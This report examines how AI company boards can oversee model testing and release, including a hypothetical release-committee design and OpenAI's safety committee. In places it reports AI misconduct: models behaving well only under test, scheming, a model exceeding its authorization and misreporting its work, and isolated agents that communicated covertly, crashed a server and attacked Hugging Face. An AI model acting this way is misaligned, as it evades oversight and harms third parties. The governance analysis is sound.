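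The argument for applying the duty strictly to AI developers starts from Blue Bell, because a company that sells only frontier models depends on their safety much as Blue Bell depended on clean ice cream. Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* argues that courts may come to treat AI as mission-critical, particularly where it is the essence of a company's business. It also argues that AI's potential for extreme harm might fit the exception the SolarWinds court left open. The directors won in SolarWinds, which the essay does not mention.

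Its analogy has a more basic weakness because food makers operate under detailed safety law, and the Delaware Supreme Court's rule in the Blue Bell case was about "central compliance risks". McCormick warns in the Teligent ruling that the better-known phrase, "mission critical", may distract from the actual rule. Cybersecurity was critical to SolarWinds, but its directors still won. On this reading, a Delaware court would care less about how dangerous a model is than about whether some law governs the danger.

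Even where the duty applies, it may have little force. Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, examined every Delaware decision on it since 1996 and concluded that its fame exceeds its effect. Boards have changed their practices in response, but courts rarely impose liability. By "oversized", Shiman means that the doctrine looks more threatening than it is, a theme he returned to in a September 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, "How Caremark Has Become Oversized".

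The record after Blue Bell supports him. The Weinberg Center calculates that about 44% of claims succeeded at the first stage in the 14 months after that ruling, but only one of twelve did in the next two years. It suggests, however, that companies may have improved their policies. If so, the duty was improving oversight even while plaintiffs were losing, and an AI developer's board might likewise set up better reporting on internal tests merely because its lawyers are worried.

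Extending the oversight duty would still be a poor way to get directors involved in product decisions. Directors are liable only if they act in bad faith, so the duty reaches boards that make no effort to oversee the company, but a board that hears a full report and approves a reckless launch could easily avoid liability. If courts dropped the bad faith requirement, directors would have good reason to protect themselves with paperwork, and judges would have to decide which models are too dangerous to release. A legislature can do better by creating specific obligations for the company, because the existing duty would then require directors to monitor whether the company meets them.

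### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices for carrying it out and how the company manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. But the company designs those practices, and the act does not require the board to approve the framework or a release.

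A whistleblower provision requires a large developer to give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share their reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. The provision gives directors information that management might prefer to keep to itself, which Teligent's board never had.

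SB 53 may also bring safety frameworks within directors' duty of oversight, because a company that ignores its own framework may now be breaking the law as well as a promise. For a company that sells only frontier models, failing to follow the framework looks like a central compliance risk. No court has held this yet, but it follows fairly directly from the Blue Bell ruling.

The first public dispute over the act shows how much depends on who interprets a framework. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place. OpenAI replied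 that its framework was ambiguously worded and required the safeguards only for a model that could also operate independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies and its internal experts' judgment.

OpenAI may always have intended this reading of the rule, but it explained the reading in the safety report it published with the model. The Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified the rule before the release. California's attorney general would not say whether the office was investigating. Whichever side is right, OpenAI both wrote the rule and decided what it meant, so a director who wants to know whether the company is obeying SB 53 would have to ask who settles such questions, and when.

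### The European Union's code

The European Union's AI Act does not regulate boards directly. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, argue that it still raises expectations of directors, because it requires companies to document their systems, assess risks in advance and keep humans in control. They also fear that directors will respond with documents and audits that replace real judgment. They write about companies that use AI, but the warning applies at least as well to developers, because so much of their boards' oversight consists of reading reports.

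The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, while Meta refused. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories assign responsibility for systemic risk (roughly, large-scale harm from the most capable models) at every level of the company. They can give oversight to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to a suitable independent body. Managers are responsible for the risks. A senior executive, who does not also run research or product development, supports and monitors their work. The code also calls for internal or external checks on whether these arrangements work.

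Signatories also agree not to go ahead with a model unless they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. The code does not require the board to make that judgment, so a company could leave it to the chief executive and have a committee supervise the process. Under the AI Act's original timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, which gives companies more reason to take these commitments seriously.

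### What is compulsory

Of the six levels of involvement, the law requires directors only to be informed, and Delaware requires that only for central legal risks. Larkmoor's directors need a regular way of learning whether the company is following its safety framework, and they must pay attention to what they learn. If Larkmoor is large enough for SB 53 to apply, the law requires the company rather than its board to set some limits, and the board may leave the drafting to managers. An EU signatory accepts more formal supervision, but not a veto.

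Directors have wide discretion over business risks, but they may not knowingly let the company break the law. If Larkmoor's directors learn that the 3 March launch would violate the company's published framework, they cannot accept the violation in order to get to market first. They have to try to stop the launch or bring it into compliance, whether or not they had set up a veto.

Without a known violation, the law does not require a board to check AI development independently, hold a veto over it, approve it in advance or direct it. A Delaware board can ordinarily adopt any of these practices by resolution. Some companies have made further commitments, as OpenAI did in its agreement with California's attorney general. Without such commitments, one developer's board could approve every release while a competitor's reads a quarterly report, and both could be obeying the law.

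## What has been proposed for testing, release and market decisions?

The law lets a board do almost as much or as little as it likes about a frontier model, so proposals for doing more come mostly from researchers who study how AI companies govern themselves. Most of these proposals would improve the evidence directors see. Far fewer would give directors a decision to make, and very few cover models already on sale.

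In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what developers should do. Fifty-one replied, and they agreed with nearly all the statements. Outside audits of powerful models before deployment were supported by 98%, and an internal audit team that reports to the board by 86%. Of the 37 people who answered the question, 81% wanted a board risk committee, a permanent committee of directors that oversees how the company manages risk. But none of the statements proposed giving directors a vote on releases or mentioned price. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because half the respondents finished within 11 minutes and the researchers acknowledge that they probably favored experts they already knew.

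### Limits and test plans before training

Directors have the most freedom before training begins, when the company has not yet spent the money and nobody can adjust a limit to fit a result. Saviano (2024), in *Politicians and nonprofits will struggle to keep AI in check*, wants boards to set "the boundaries of ethical tolerance" for all their companies' AI projects. He writes about companies in general and does not describe such a boundary for a frontier model. More concretely, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that auditors ask for a statement of how much risk the company accepts, in numbers where possible, such as zero tolerance for help with biological weapons or a ceiling on how much a model may add to a hacker's abilities. The auditors would then compare this statement with the models the company deployed.

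Both proposals amount to setting limits. Researchers have hardly developed the idea that directors should also approve the test plan. In the survey, 94% supported a statement calling for a risk assessment before training, but it left that assessment to the company.

A limit on how often safeguards may fail means little unless the board also sets a test plan. Larkmoor's model met the board's 5% limit because the company's own testers got past its safeguards in only nine of 200 attempts (4.5%). But if the safeguards really failed 5% of the time, a run of 200 attempts would produce nine or fewer successes about 45% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the true failure rate is within the limit. To keep the chance of passing such a model below one in twenty, the board would have to allow no more than four successes in 200 attempts. It would also have to decide who does the testing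 and how long they get, since the outside testers who took longer succeeded 31 times.

### Checking the company's own tests

The most developed proposals concern checking, and they borrow from banking. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) makes the people who build and sell the models responsible for managing the risks. Risk and compliance staff advise them and challenge their work. Both groups belong to management. A separate internal audit team reports to the board and checks whether they are doing their jobs.

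Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the chief risk officer would tell directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit would tell them how far to trust that report. At Larkmoor, the risk officer would report the 4.5%, and the head of audit would add that the safety group had tested safeguards it helped to design.

Schuett argues that evaluations can mislead in several ways. A company may never test for a capability, or its laboratory results may not carry over to real use. Staff who want to launch may explain away a worrying result, and a model may behave well only because it can tell it is being tested. Auditors could compare the company's tests with those of other developers, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. With enough expertise, they could test for deception themselves.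 They could also attend meetings and interview staff to check whether the company follows its safety framework. Schuett thinks this check is necessary because a pause would be so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to conclude the safeguards are adequate.

Gomez and colleagues would have a company keep an in-house head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. The specialists would examine the most sensitive material in a secure environment from which they cannot export data. Gomez and colleagues also distinguish between auditing decisions and auditing the technology. Audits of decisions are cheap and their findings stay valid for longer, but a company's procedures can look sound while its controls fail. In 2017, the credit reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies, but hackers still got in through known weaknesses that it had not patched.

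Time is a problem for any such audit. Even a rapid one takes six to eight weeks, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. Auditors therefore can't examine every release from scratch, and would have to review the company's testing methods in advance and then confirm that it used them.

There is little evidence that internal audit, a form of independent checking, reduces risk. In 2022 Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three-part arrangement works. He found a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units, but a manager's perception is a poor measure of safety. He also acknowledges that auditors add friction and can fall under the influence of senior management.

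Directors could also commission their own evaluations. Schuett would let internal audit hire outside auditors or a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses. It matters whether management or the board hires the testers, even if the tests are identical, because whoever hires them decides what they look for, sees the raw results first and chooses whether to pay for more testing. The proposals include much less on what directors should do when the board's results and management's disagree, as they did at Larkmoor.

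Safety staff could be a cheaper source of information. Schuett proposes that internal audit receive whistleblower reports. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, would also let an ethics board receive them and pass them to the directors' risk committee. Their example is an engineer who finds a severe flaw and whose research lead threatens to fire her for raising it. They call the role promising but warn that it could easily make things worse. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to share such reports with directors every quarter, but a warning raised the week before a launch could reach them after the model is out. Reports meant to affect releases would have to reach a director within days.

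### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that connects test results and other evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It begins with a claim, for instance that selling a model to the public will not noticeably increase successful cyberattacks. The developer might support this by showing that the model is too weak to help attackers. If the model could help them, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards prevent it from doing so, or that staff would notice an attack and cut off access in time. Each step needs its own evidence, so a critic can see which one to challenge.

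Larkmoor can't claim that its model is too weak, so its case would rest on its safeguards and monitoring. A director doesn't need to be an engineer to ask why a 4.5% failure rate is low enough, or whether the monitoring would catch one attacker with twenty accounts. These are better questions than a table of scores would prompt.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports that researchers have not yet agreed on how to build a safety case for a frontier model or what standard it must meet, and that early ones will be somewhat experimental. The paper recommends that companies set up internal reviews and bring in third parties, and argues that safety cases can inform decisions before researchers agree.

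A board committee could be one of the reviewers, either to stay informed or to give prior approval. In both cases someone has to argue against the managers' case, because managers will choose which evidence to present and in what order, and part-time directors may be too easily persuaded by a fluent argument.

### Use inside the company

Outside rules help least with internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that legal duties for AI apply mainly once a company releases a system, whereas drug companies must give the FDA their trial protocols and results before and during testing. In the 2023 survey, 78% of the 36 people who answered agreed that developers should treat internal deployment like external deployment and assess the risks first. Few other statements in the survey had less support.

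The fullest design, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, is an Internal Deployment Oversight Board with the final say on whether and how staff may use a new model. Experts would first test the model for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), because a scheming model could fake its results on every other test. The company would then decide who gets access. For example, security researchers might have full use of the model and the sales team none. The board could review usage daily, audit permissions after near misses, and see alerts about unusual use. The company could also cap the share of critical code that a model may write on its own.

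This goes beyond prior approval, since a body that reviews usage every day is close to directing the work. Part-time directors could not do it. Stix and colleagues suggest an external board or a team in a government agency instead. A company that wanted its directors involved could have a board committee approve the first internal use of any model above a set capability and have full-time staff monitor it afterward.

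### Veto or prior approval

Many proposals would let directors block a release but don't settle what happens if the directors don't respond. Suppose a committee has three members, needs at least two present, and decides by a majority of those present. The table shows what happens to a release that management wants.

| What the committee does | Committee holds a veto | Committee must approve first |
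|---|---|---|
| Two members favor the release | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Two members oppose it | Stops | Does not go ahead |
| One favors it, one opposes it, one is away | Goes ahead | Does not go ahead |
| Only one member attends | Goes ahead | Does not go ahead |
| Members want more time but take no vote | Goes ahead | Does not go ahead |

The two rules differ only when directors are slow or divided, which is likely when the evidence is in dispute.

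Vetoes and prior approval also give managers different incentives. A manager who is determined to launch benefits from sending 900 pages two days before a veto deadline, whereas under prior approval, late or confusing papers delay the manager's own launch. Prior approval loses this advantage if the committee's silence counts as consent after ten days, because the launch then goes ahead unless the committee objects, as it would under a veto with a longer notice period.

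Schuett, Reuel and Carlier warn that if a body's rules require too many members to attend or agree, it may be unable to decide anything, which could bias it toward inaction. A demanding quorum makes a release harder if the body must approve it first but easier if the body can only veto it, so inaction is not always cautious.

Requiring prior approval lets one absent director hold up a harmless product, so it makes most sense for steps that the company can't undo, such as giving customers copies of a model, and for the first release of a model much more capable than its predecessors. For a wider launch of a model that runs on the company's own computers, a veto is probably enough, since the company can switch off access if the directors object late.

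### Outsiders with a say over release

The ethics board that Schuett, Reuel and Carlier describe might write the company's general strategy for releasing models. It could also review particular releases, by examining the risks itself, checking the company's own assessment or commissioning an outside one. Its members might only advise, or might be able to veto or delay a release. The paper is a guide to a company's options, so it does not recommend one level of involvement.

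A company could give an ethics board a binding veto only by signing a contract with an external board. But Schuett, Reuel and Carlier note that the worst legal consequence of ignoring the ethics board's decision would be liability for breach of contract, and that the contract could allow the company's directors to override the decision. A company that expected a launch to earn billions might pay the damages and go ahead. A committee of directors has more formal authority, because the chief executive works for the board of directors.

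In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, published in July, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) urged AI companies to create independent bodies that make specific decisions and publish their reasons. Both are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 and which makes binding rulings on posts on Meta's platforms. Each new body would have funding that the company could not take back, and members with fixed terms whom the company could remove only for cause. Some of its decisions would bind the company and others would be advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both.

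Their evidence is the Oversight Board's record of more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's count, Meta adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in the oversight model they recommend, though they also call their board "far from perfect". The bigger problem is that rulings on posts are a poor guide to rulings on frontier models, because a decision about a dangerous model has to come before its release, whereas Meta can delete or restore a post at any time.

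The Oversight Board also relies on international human rights law, which does not specify whether a 4.5% failure rate is acceptable. Yoshino and Lemos would accept standards that a company has committed to in advance, which could include a published safety framework. But they do not say whether a company would have to wait for the body's agreement before a release, so their proposal could mean either a veto or prior approval. Directors could still adopt its safeguards for the body's members. A board can ordinarily dissolve its own committees, so a guaranteed budget and fixed terms would make it easier for a release committee to make unpopular decisions.

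### Decisions about the market

The proposals for the period after release are mostly about what the company should do, with little on who should decide it. Staged access is the best developed. In the 2023 survey, 92% agreed that developers should start with few users and applications and add more as they become more confident that a model is safe. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier would have an ethics board write such a strategy, and they cite GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages, starting with smaller versions. They also suggest selling online access to a model instead of distributing copies, so that the company can check who its customers are and cut them off. Neither paper has directors decide when a model moves to the next stage. A board could take on that decision fairly easily by setting the conditions for each stage in advance and holding a veto over each expansion.

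In the survey, 98% of respondents supported restrictions on who can use a powerful model and how. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier write that an ethics board could advise directors on commercial strategy and on partnerships, including military ones. Such advice may have little effect when a company is excited about a product. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned.

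The proposals barely address pricing, although it affects how many attempts an attacker can afford. If each attempt to defeat Larkmoor's safeguards has a 4.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 15 attempts give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once, and 50 give a 90% chance. At the outside testers' rate of 15.5%, 14 attempts give a 90% chance. A flat monthly fee for unlimited use makes every extra attempt free, and commission on usage gives sales staff a reason not to ask what a heavy customer is doing. If Larkmoor monitored usage and closed an account after three suspicious attempts, the attacker's chance per account would fall to about 13% at the 4.5% rate.

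A board could deal with this by setting limits, for example by banning unlimited plans for models with dangerous cyber abilities, or banning bonuses on sales to customers the company has not vetted. Choosing the prices would mean directing the work, and directors have no obvious advantage over managers at setting prices.

Almost all survey respondents wanted an emergency plan, which might include switching off a system or restricting access. Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors check that the company can reverse a deployment. But the survey statement does not name who may order a withdrawal, and a chief executive whose product is earning money has reasons to wait for more information.

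### A complete release gate

A release gate is a point a model cannot pass until certain people agree. The example below combines several of these proposals, and another board could reasonably choose different numbers.

Larkmoor's board appoints a release committee of five independent directors and two alternates. Management needs the committee's approval before it gives outsiders access to a new frontier model, removes a safeguard, or gives a released model significant new powers, such as operating a computer unsupervised. If management only wants to offer an approved model to more customers, it gives ten days' notice, and the committee can veto the move.

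| Document due | Author | Days before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal naming the exact version, customers, excluded uses and prices | Chief executive | 30 |
| Safety case, including the strongest known objections | Management | 30 |
| All evaluation results, including those of abandoned tests | Safety group | 30 |
| Signed opinion for or against release, with any staff dissent | Head of safety | 30 |
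| Withdrawal plan and the date of its last rehearsal | Management | 30 |
| Report on whether staff followed the test plan that the committee approved before training | Internal audit | 14 |
| Results of the committee's own tests | Outside testers | 14 |

*Deadlines.* The outside testers get the model six weeks before launch and have four weeks to test it. Members send written questions 20 days before launch. Ten days later they hear management defend the safety case and the testers attack it, and then question the head of safety without the chief executive present. Members vote five days before launch. They may approve, approve with conditions, refuse, or postpone once for up to 30 days if they list the evidence they are waiting for. If they have not voted by the launch date, the model stays unreleased and the full board meets within a week to find out why.

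The quorum is four of the five members, and approval needs three votes however many attend. If three members could meet and decide by majority, two directors could release a model. An alternate replaces anyone who is ill, is traveling or has a conflict of interest, so absence alone rarely causes a delay.

To limit conflicts of interest, a committee member steps aside if she owns shares in a competitor or major customer, holds more than a tenth of her wealth in Larkmoor shares, or receives pay that depends on sales. Managers answer questions but leave before the committee deliberates. The committee picks the outside testers and pays them the same fee whatever they find.

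*Grounds for refusal.* The committee must refuse a release if it would break the law or Larkmoor's published safety framework, or if a document is missing or seriously wrong. It may refuse if the safety case does not answer a serious objection, if management cannot explain why its results differ from the outside testers', or if the company could not withdraw the model quickly. It may also refuse if members judge that the remaining risk to the public outweighs the benefit. A competitor's launch date is not a reason to approve. When the committee refuses, it lists the changes or evidence that would lead it to reconsider.

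*Emergency withdrawal.* The chair, any two members or the head of safety can suspend access immediately if someone uses the model to cause serious harm, if the model enters outside systems without permission, or if its safeguards turn out to fail more often than the limit allows. Customers go back to the previous model. The committee meets within 72 hours, and the suspension lasts until the committee votes. A suspension can't retrieve copies of the model once they are distributed, so any plan to distribute copies needs all five votes.

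*Written record.* Within a week of the vote, the committee's secretary records the documents, the questions, any conditions, and each member's vote and reasons. Internal audit compares a digital fingerprint of the approved model with the one on sale, as Gomez and colleagues recommend, and checks each year for releases that went ahead despite unresolved objections. Larkmoor publishes a summary that omits anything useful to attackers and says so. An approval expires after six months, or sooner if the model takes on a different role. Without such a limit, as a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) explains, directors can have a clean process on paper and still be answering for a system that no longer does the job they reviewed.

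On 1 February Larkmoor's chief executive applies for a general launch on 3 March, reporting a failure rate of 4.5%. On 17 February the outside testers report 15.5%. Larkmoor's published framework now includes its 5% limit, so the committee has to refuse the application on 26 February. It tells her that it would reconsider if testers could defeat repaired safeguards no more than four times in 200, or if she limited the release to customers the company had vetted. She drops the general launch and applies to supply forty security firms instead. She decides the new plan and its prices, and the committee can only approve or refuse the plan.

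## What can the boards of AI companies do today, and what have they done?

Larkmoor's release committee is invented, but OpenAI has something like it, a committee of directors that can halt a release. Its chair has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a delay. At other AI developers, the board's role in releases is smaller or harder to determine, and for most of them the public record is a few sentences in a safety framework.

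### How OpenAI's committee came about

In December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back, the company published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which covers the most severe risks from its models. Under the framework, management would decide whether a model was safe enough to release, and the board could reverse the decision. Directors can make little use of that right unless they follow the decisions closely, which is hard for a full board that meets several times a year.

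OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Altman stepped down from the committee later that year, which observers took as a step toward independence. The chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. A resolution of 15 September 2024 sets out the committee's authority, but OpenAI had still not published it two years later. OpenAI (2025) wrote in a February summary of its safety commitments that the committee oversees major releases and can delay one "until safety concerns are resolved".

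By then the committee's future was in doubt. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit whose board controlled the commercial business outright, but in December 2024 it proposed to separate the nonprofit from the business. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy coalition that opposed the plan, explains in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have kept only a minority shareholder's influence over the company and turned to charitable work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to change course. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for a list of commitments.

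Kolter said at the time that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. But a board can ordinarily change its committees' powers whenever it likes, whereas after October 2025 OpenAI's board would have to answer to two states if it weakened this committee.

### What California and Delaware secured

OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation, not the company.

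In its memorandum with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) recorded that the committee may require extra safeguards, or stop a release altogether, even if the model's risk falls within the thresholds that would normally allow the company to go ahead. The committee can therefore stop a model that passes every test in OpenAI's own framework. Larkmoor's directors, who had set a 5% limit and then received a result of 4.5%, would have had to improvise to do the same.

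On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule applies to the committee's members when they act for it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same commitments.

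This rule departs sharply from ordinary corporate law. Directors elsewhere who delay a profitable model should be able to explain how the delay serves the company. OpenAI's directors don't need to, and they may not consider the lost revenue at all. They can still consider what the public loses by waiting, since the mission is about benefit as well as safety. A manager could also argue that a rival with weaker safeguards would fill the gap. The rule therefore excludes lost revenue, the worst argument for a hasty release, but allows these better ones.

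The rule also covers only "safety and security", a phrase OpenAI has not publicly defined. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering lobbying. It probably doesn't cover pricing either, even though a flat fee for unlimited use makes an attacker's work cheaper.

The agreement gives the committee's chair a right to attend the company's board meetings and to receive whatever its directors receive, including any extra safety information. Kolter would still not learn about something that managers had also kept from the company's directors, as happened at Teligent. The Foundation can, however, ask the company for staff, research access and technology free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

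California can take a dispute over the agreement to a court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement alone. The committee itself is somewhat less protected, because the Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority but does not need consent. To challenge a change, the attorney general would have to argue that it broke the promise that the committee "will continue to have" its power to halt releases.

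The committee's membership is a more obvious weakness. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's review of the first year, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, of whom only Kolter and Paul Christiano do not also sit on the company's board. When the agreements were signed, three of the committee's four members sat on both boards. Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, so if nobody has left, company directors still hold three of its five seats. On the committee, they must ignore the shareholders whose financial interests they have to look after in most of their other work.

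The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company's growth. It received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee toward speed. But the Foundation's structure protects committee members from investors. Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can remove company directors, up to a third of them in any 12 months, but they can't remove anyone from the Foundation's board, and so can't remove anyone from the committee.

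### Who decides on a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's management, not the committee, makes the first decision on whether to release a model. Under the current *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, staff test the model and write a report on what it can do. If it reaches a capability threshold, they write another on its safeguards and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints for a year at a time, reviews both reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk.

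The leadership can also decide without the advisory group, so the group cannot "filibuster" a launch. The committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

If Larkmoor followed these rules, its safety group would send the 4.5% result to the advisory group, the advisory group would probably recommend release, and the chief executive would set the date of 3 March. The committee could then stop the launch, even though the model had met the limit, but it might not act if two of its members were travelling and nobody called a meeting.

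OpenAI's documents differ on whether a launch must wait for the board committee's approval. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the launch goes ahead unless the committee uses its right to reverse the decision. In its memorandum with California, OpenAI instead promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, which sounds like prior approval. The Foundation and the company were to write the details into a contract, which is not public. The memorandum also describes the right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. That practice apparently included a final review by the committee before major releases, so those releases may have needed its approval all along.

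OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) leaves unclear whether the committee must review every release. OpenAI wrote that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and "overseen" by the committee. "May" would be an odd word if these steps were mandatory. The safest reading is that the committee can veto any release and reviews at least the major ones in advance.

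The committee has much less influence over the limits themselves. The advisory group recommends changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and the leadership decides, as with a release. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival, but it would not need the committee's agreement. Most boards that involve themselves in safety start by setting limits and leave individual cases to management. OpenAI has done nearly the reverse, which gives its committee a lot of power late in the process, when stopping is most expensive.

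### The 2026 changes

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. The company's legal staff manage changes to it and present material updates to the committee "for oversight". The directors of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides the models in Europe, are responsible for overseeing systemic risk there. The new document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides on a release.

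OpenAI describes the older *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. But SB 53 exposes a company to penalties for breaking its published framework, which for OpenAI is the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*. In its September review of how OpenAI was keeping its commitments, Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. The older framework covers important models that only staff use, while the newer one mostly covers models released to outsiders and covers internal use only in some cases. The older framework also commits OpenAI to working with outside testers when it judges that deeper testing is warranted and suitable testers are available, whereas under the newer one the company "may" seek their input.

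OpenAI had also expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached the "Critical" level, since the 2025 version sets out no detailed safeguards for such models. In August 2026 the company paused its largest planned training run while it prepared a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Training restarted on 28 August. OpenAI had not published the new version by 1 September, when Astra became the first model rated "Critical", according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

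OpenAI put safeguards on Astra, including isolated test environments and extra monitoring. Not For Private Gain objects that the company improvised them when it should have had them ready. The objection is fair, and the committee was best placed to raise it in time, because it could have made the update a condition of restarting the training run. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee tried.

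OpenAI has since moved toward requiring written safety arguments before it trains a model further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says the company is still working on a framework to codify the practice. Such a requirement would give the committee specific documents to examine before training, if OpenAI chose to send them.

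### Has the committee used its power?

For a long time, nobody would say whether Kolter's committee had ever halted or changed a release. When the Associated Press asked him in November 2025, he declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential.

He answered under oath on 12 May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had asked for more information before its final review many other times, which also delayed models. He said there had been no pushback.

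Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that any board-level body at a major AI developer has affected a release. As the committee's chair, he has some interest in showing that it works, but he was testifying in court, where lying would have been a crime. He did not name the models, give the reasons or say how long any delay lasted, at least in the passages that have been quoted. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays that caused them little trouble.

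No public source shows the committee cancelling a release or ordering a change to a model. The closest thing to a cancellation appears to have come from management. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for how it reported its work to users. The model had become better at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. Both accounts attribute the decision to the company, and neither mentions the committee. The decision cannot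 be one of Kolter's two formal requests, since he testified more than four months earlier.

The committee may still have influenced the decision. Managers who expect a veto have good reason to hold a model back themselves, and this kind of influence leaves no record. But the facts are also consistent with the committee learning of the decision afterward. The company was already under heavy pressure that September after several embarrassing incidents, and it had a meeting with President Trump the next day.

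The committee's role in the Hugging Face breach is just as unclear, and in this case there were decisions it might have changed. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the weeks before the attack from OpenAI's technical report, a conference talk by its researchers and press reports. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating through an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

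Resuming a test on 7 July was a safety decision about model development, which the committee has authority to oversee. It is not public whether anyone told its members about the earlier signs. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the investigation. Part-time directors would not normally hear about a crashed server, nor should they be expected to. But they could require managers to report any escape from a test environment and to wait for approval before restarting the test. A power to halt releases, used only at release, would have come too late to address the earlier signs or the decision to resume the test.

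### The outside review

Not For Private Gain reviewed each of the 2025 commitments. Its authors work at the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI and had fought the restructuring, so their favorable findings carry extra weight. Citing Kolter's testimony, they conclude that OpenAI is complying with the commitment on the committee's power to halt releases. They have not seen the contract that gives the committee its approval right, so they only presume that OpenAI is complying on that point.

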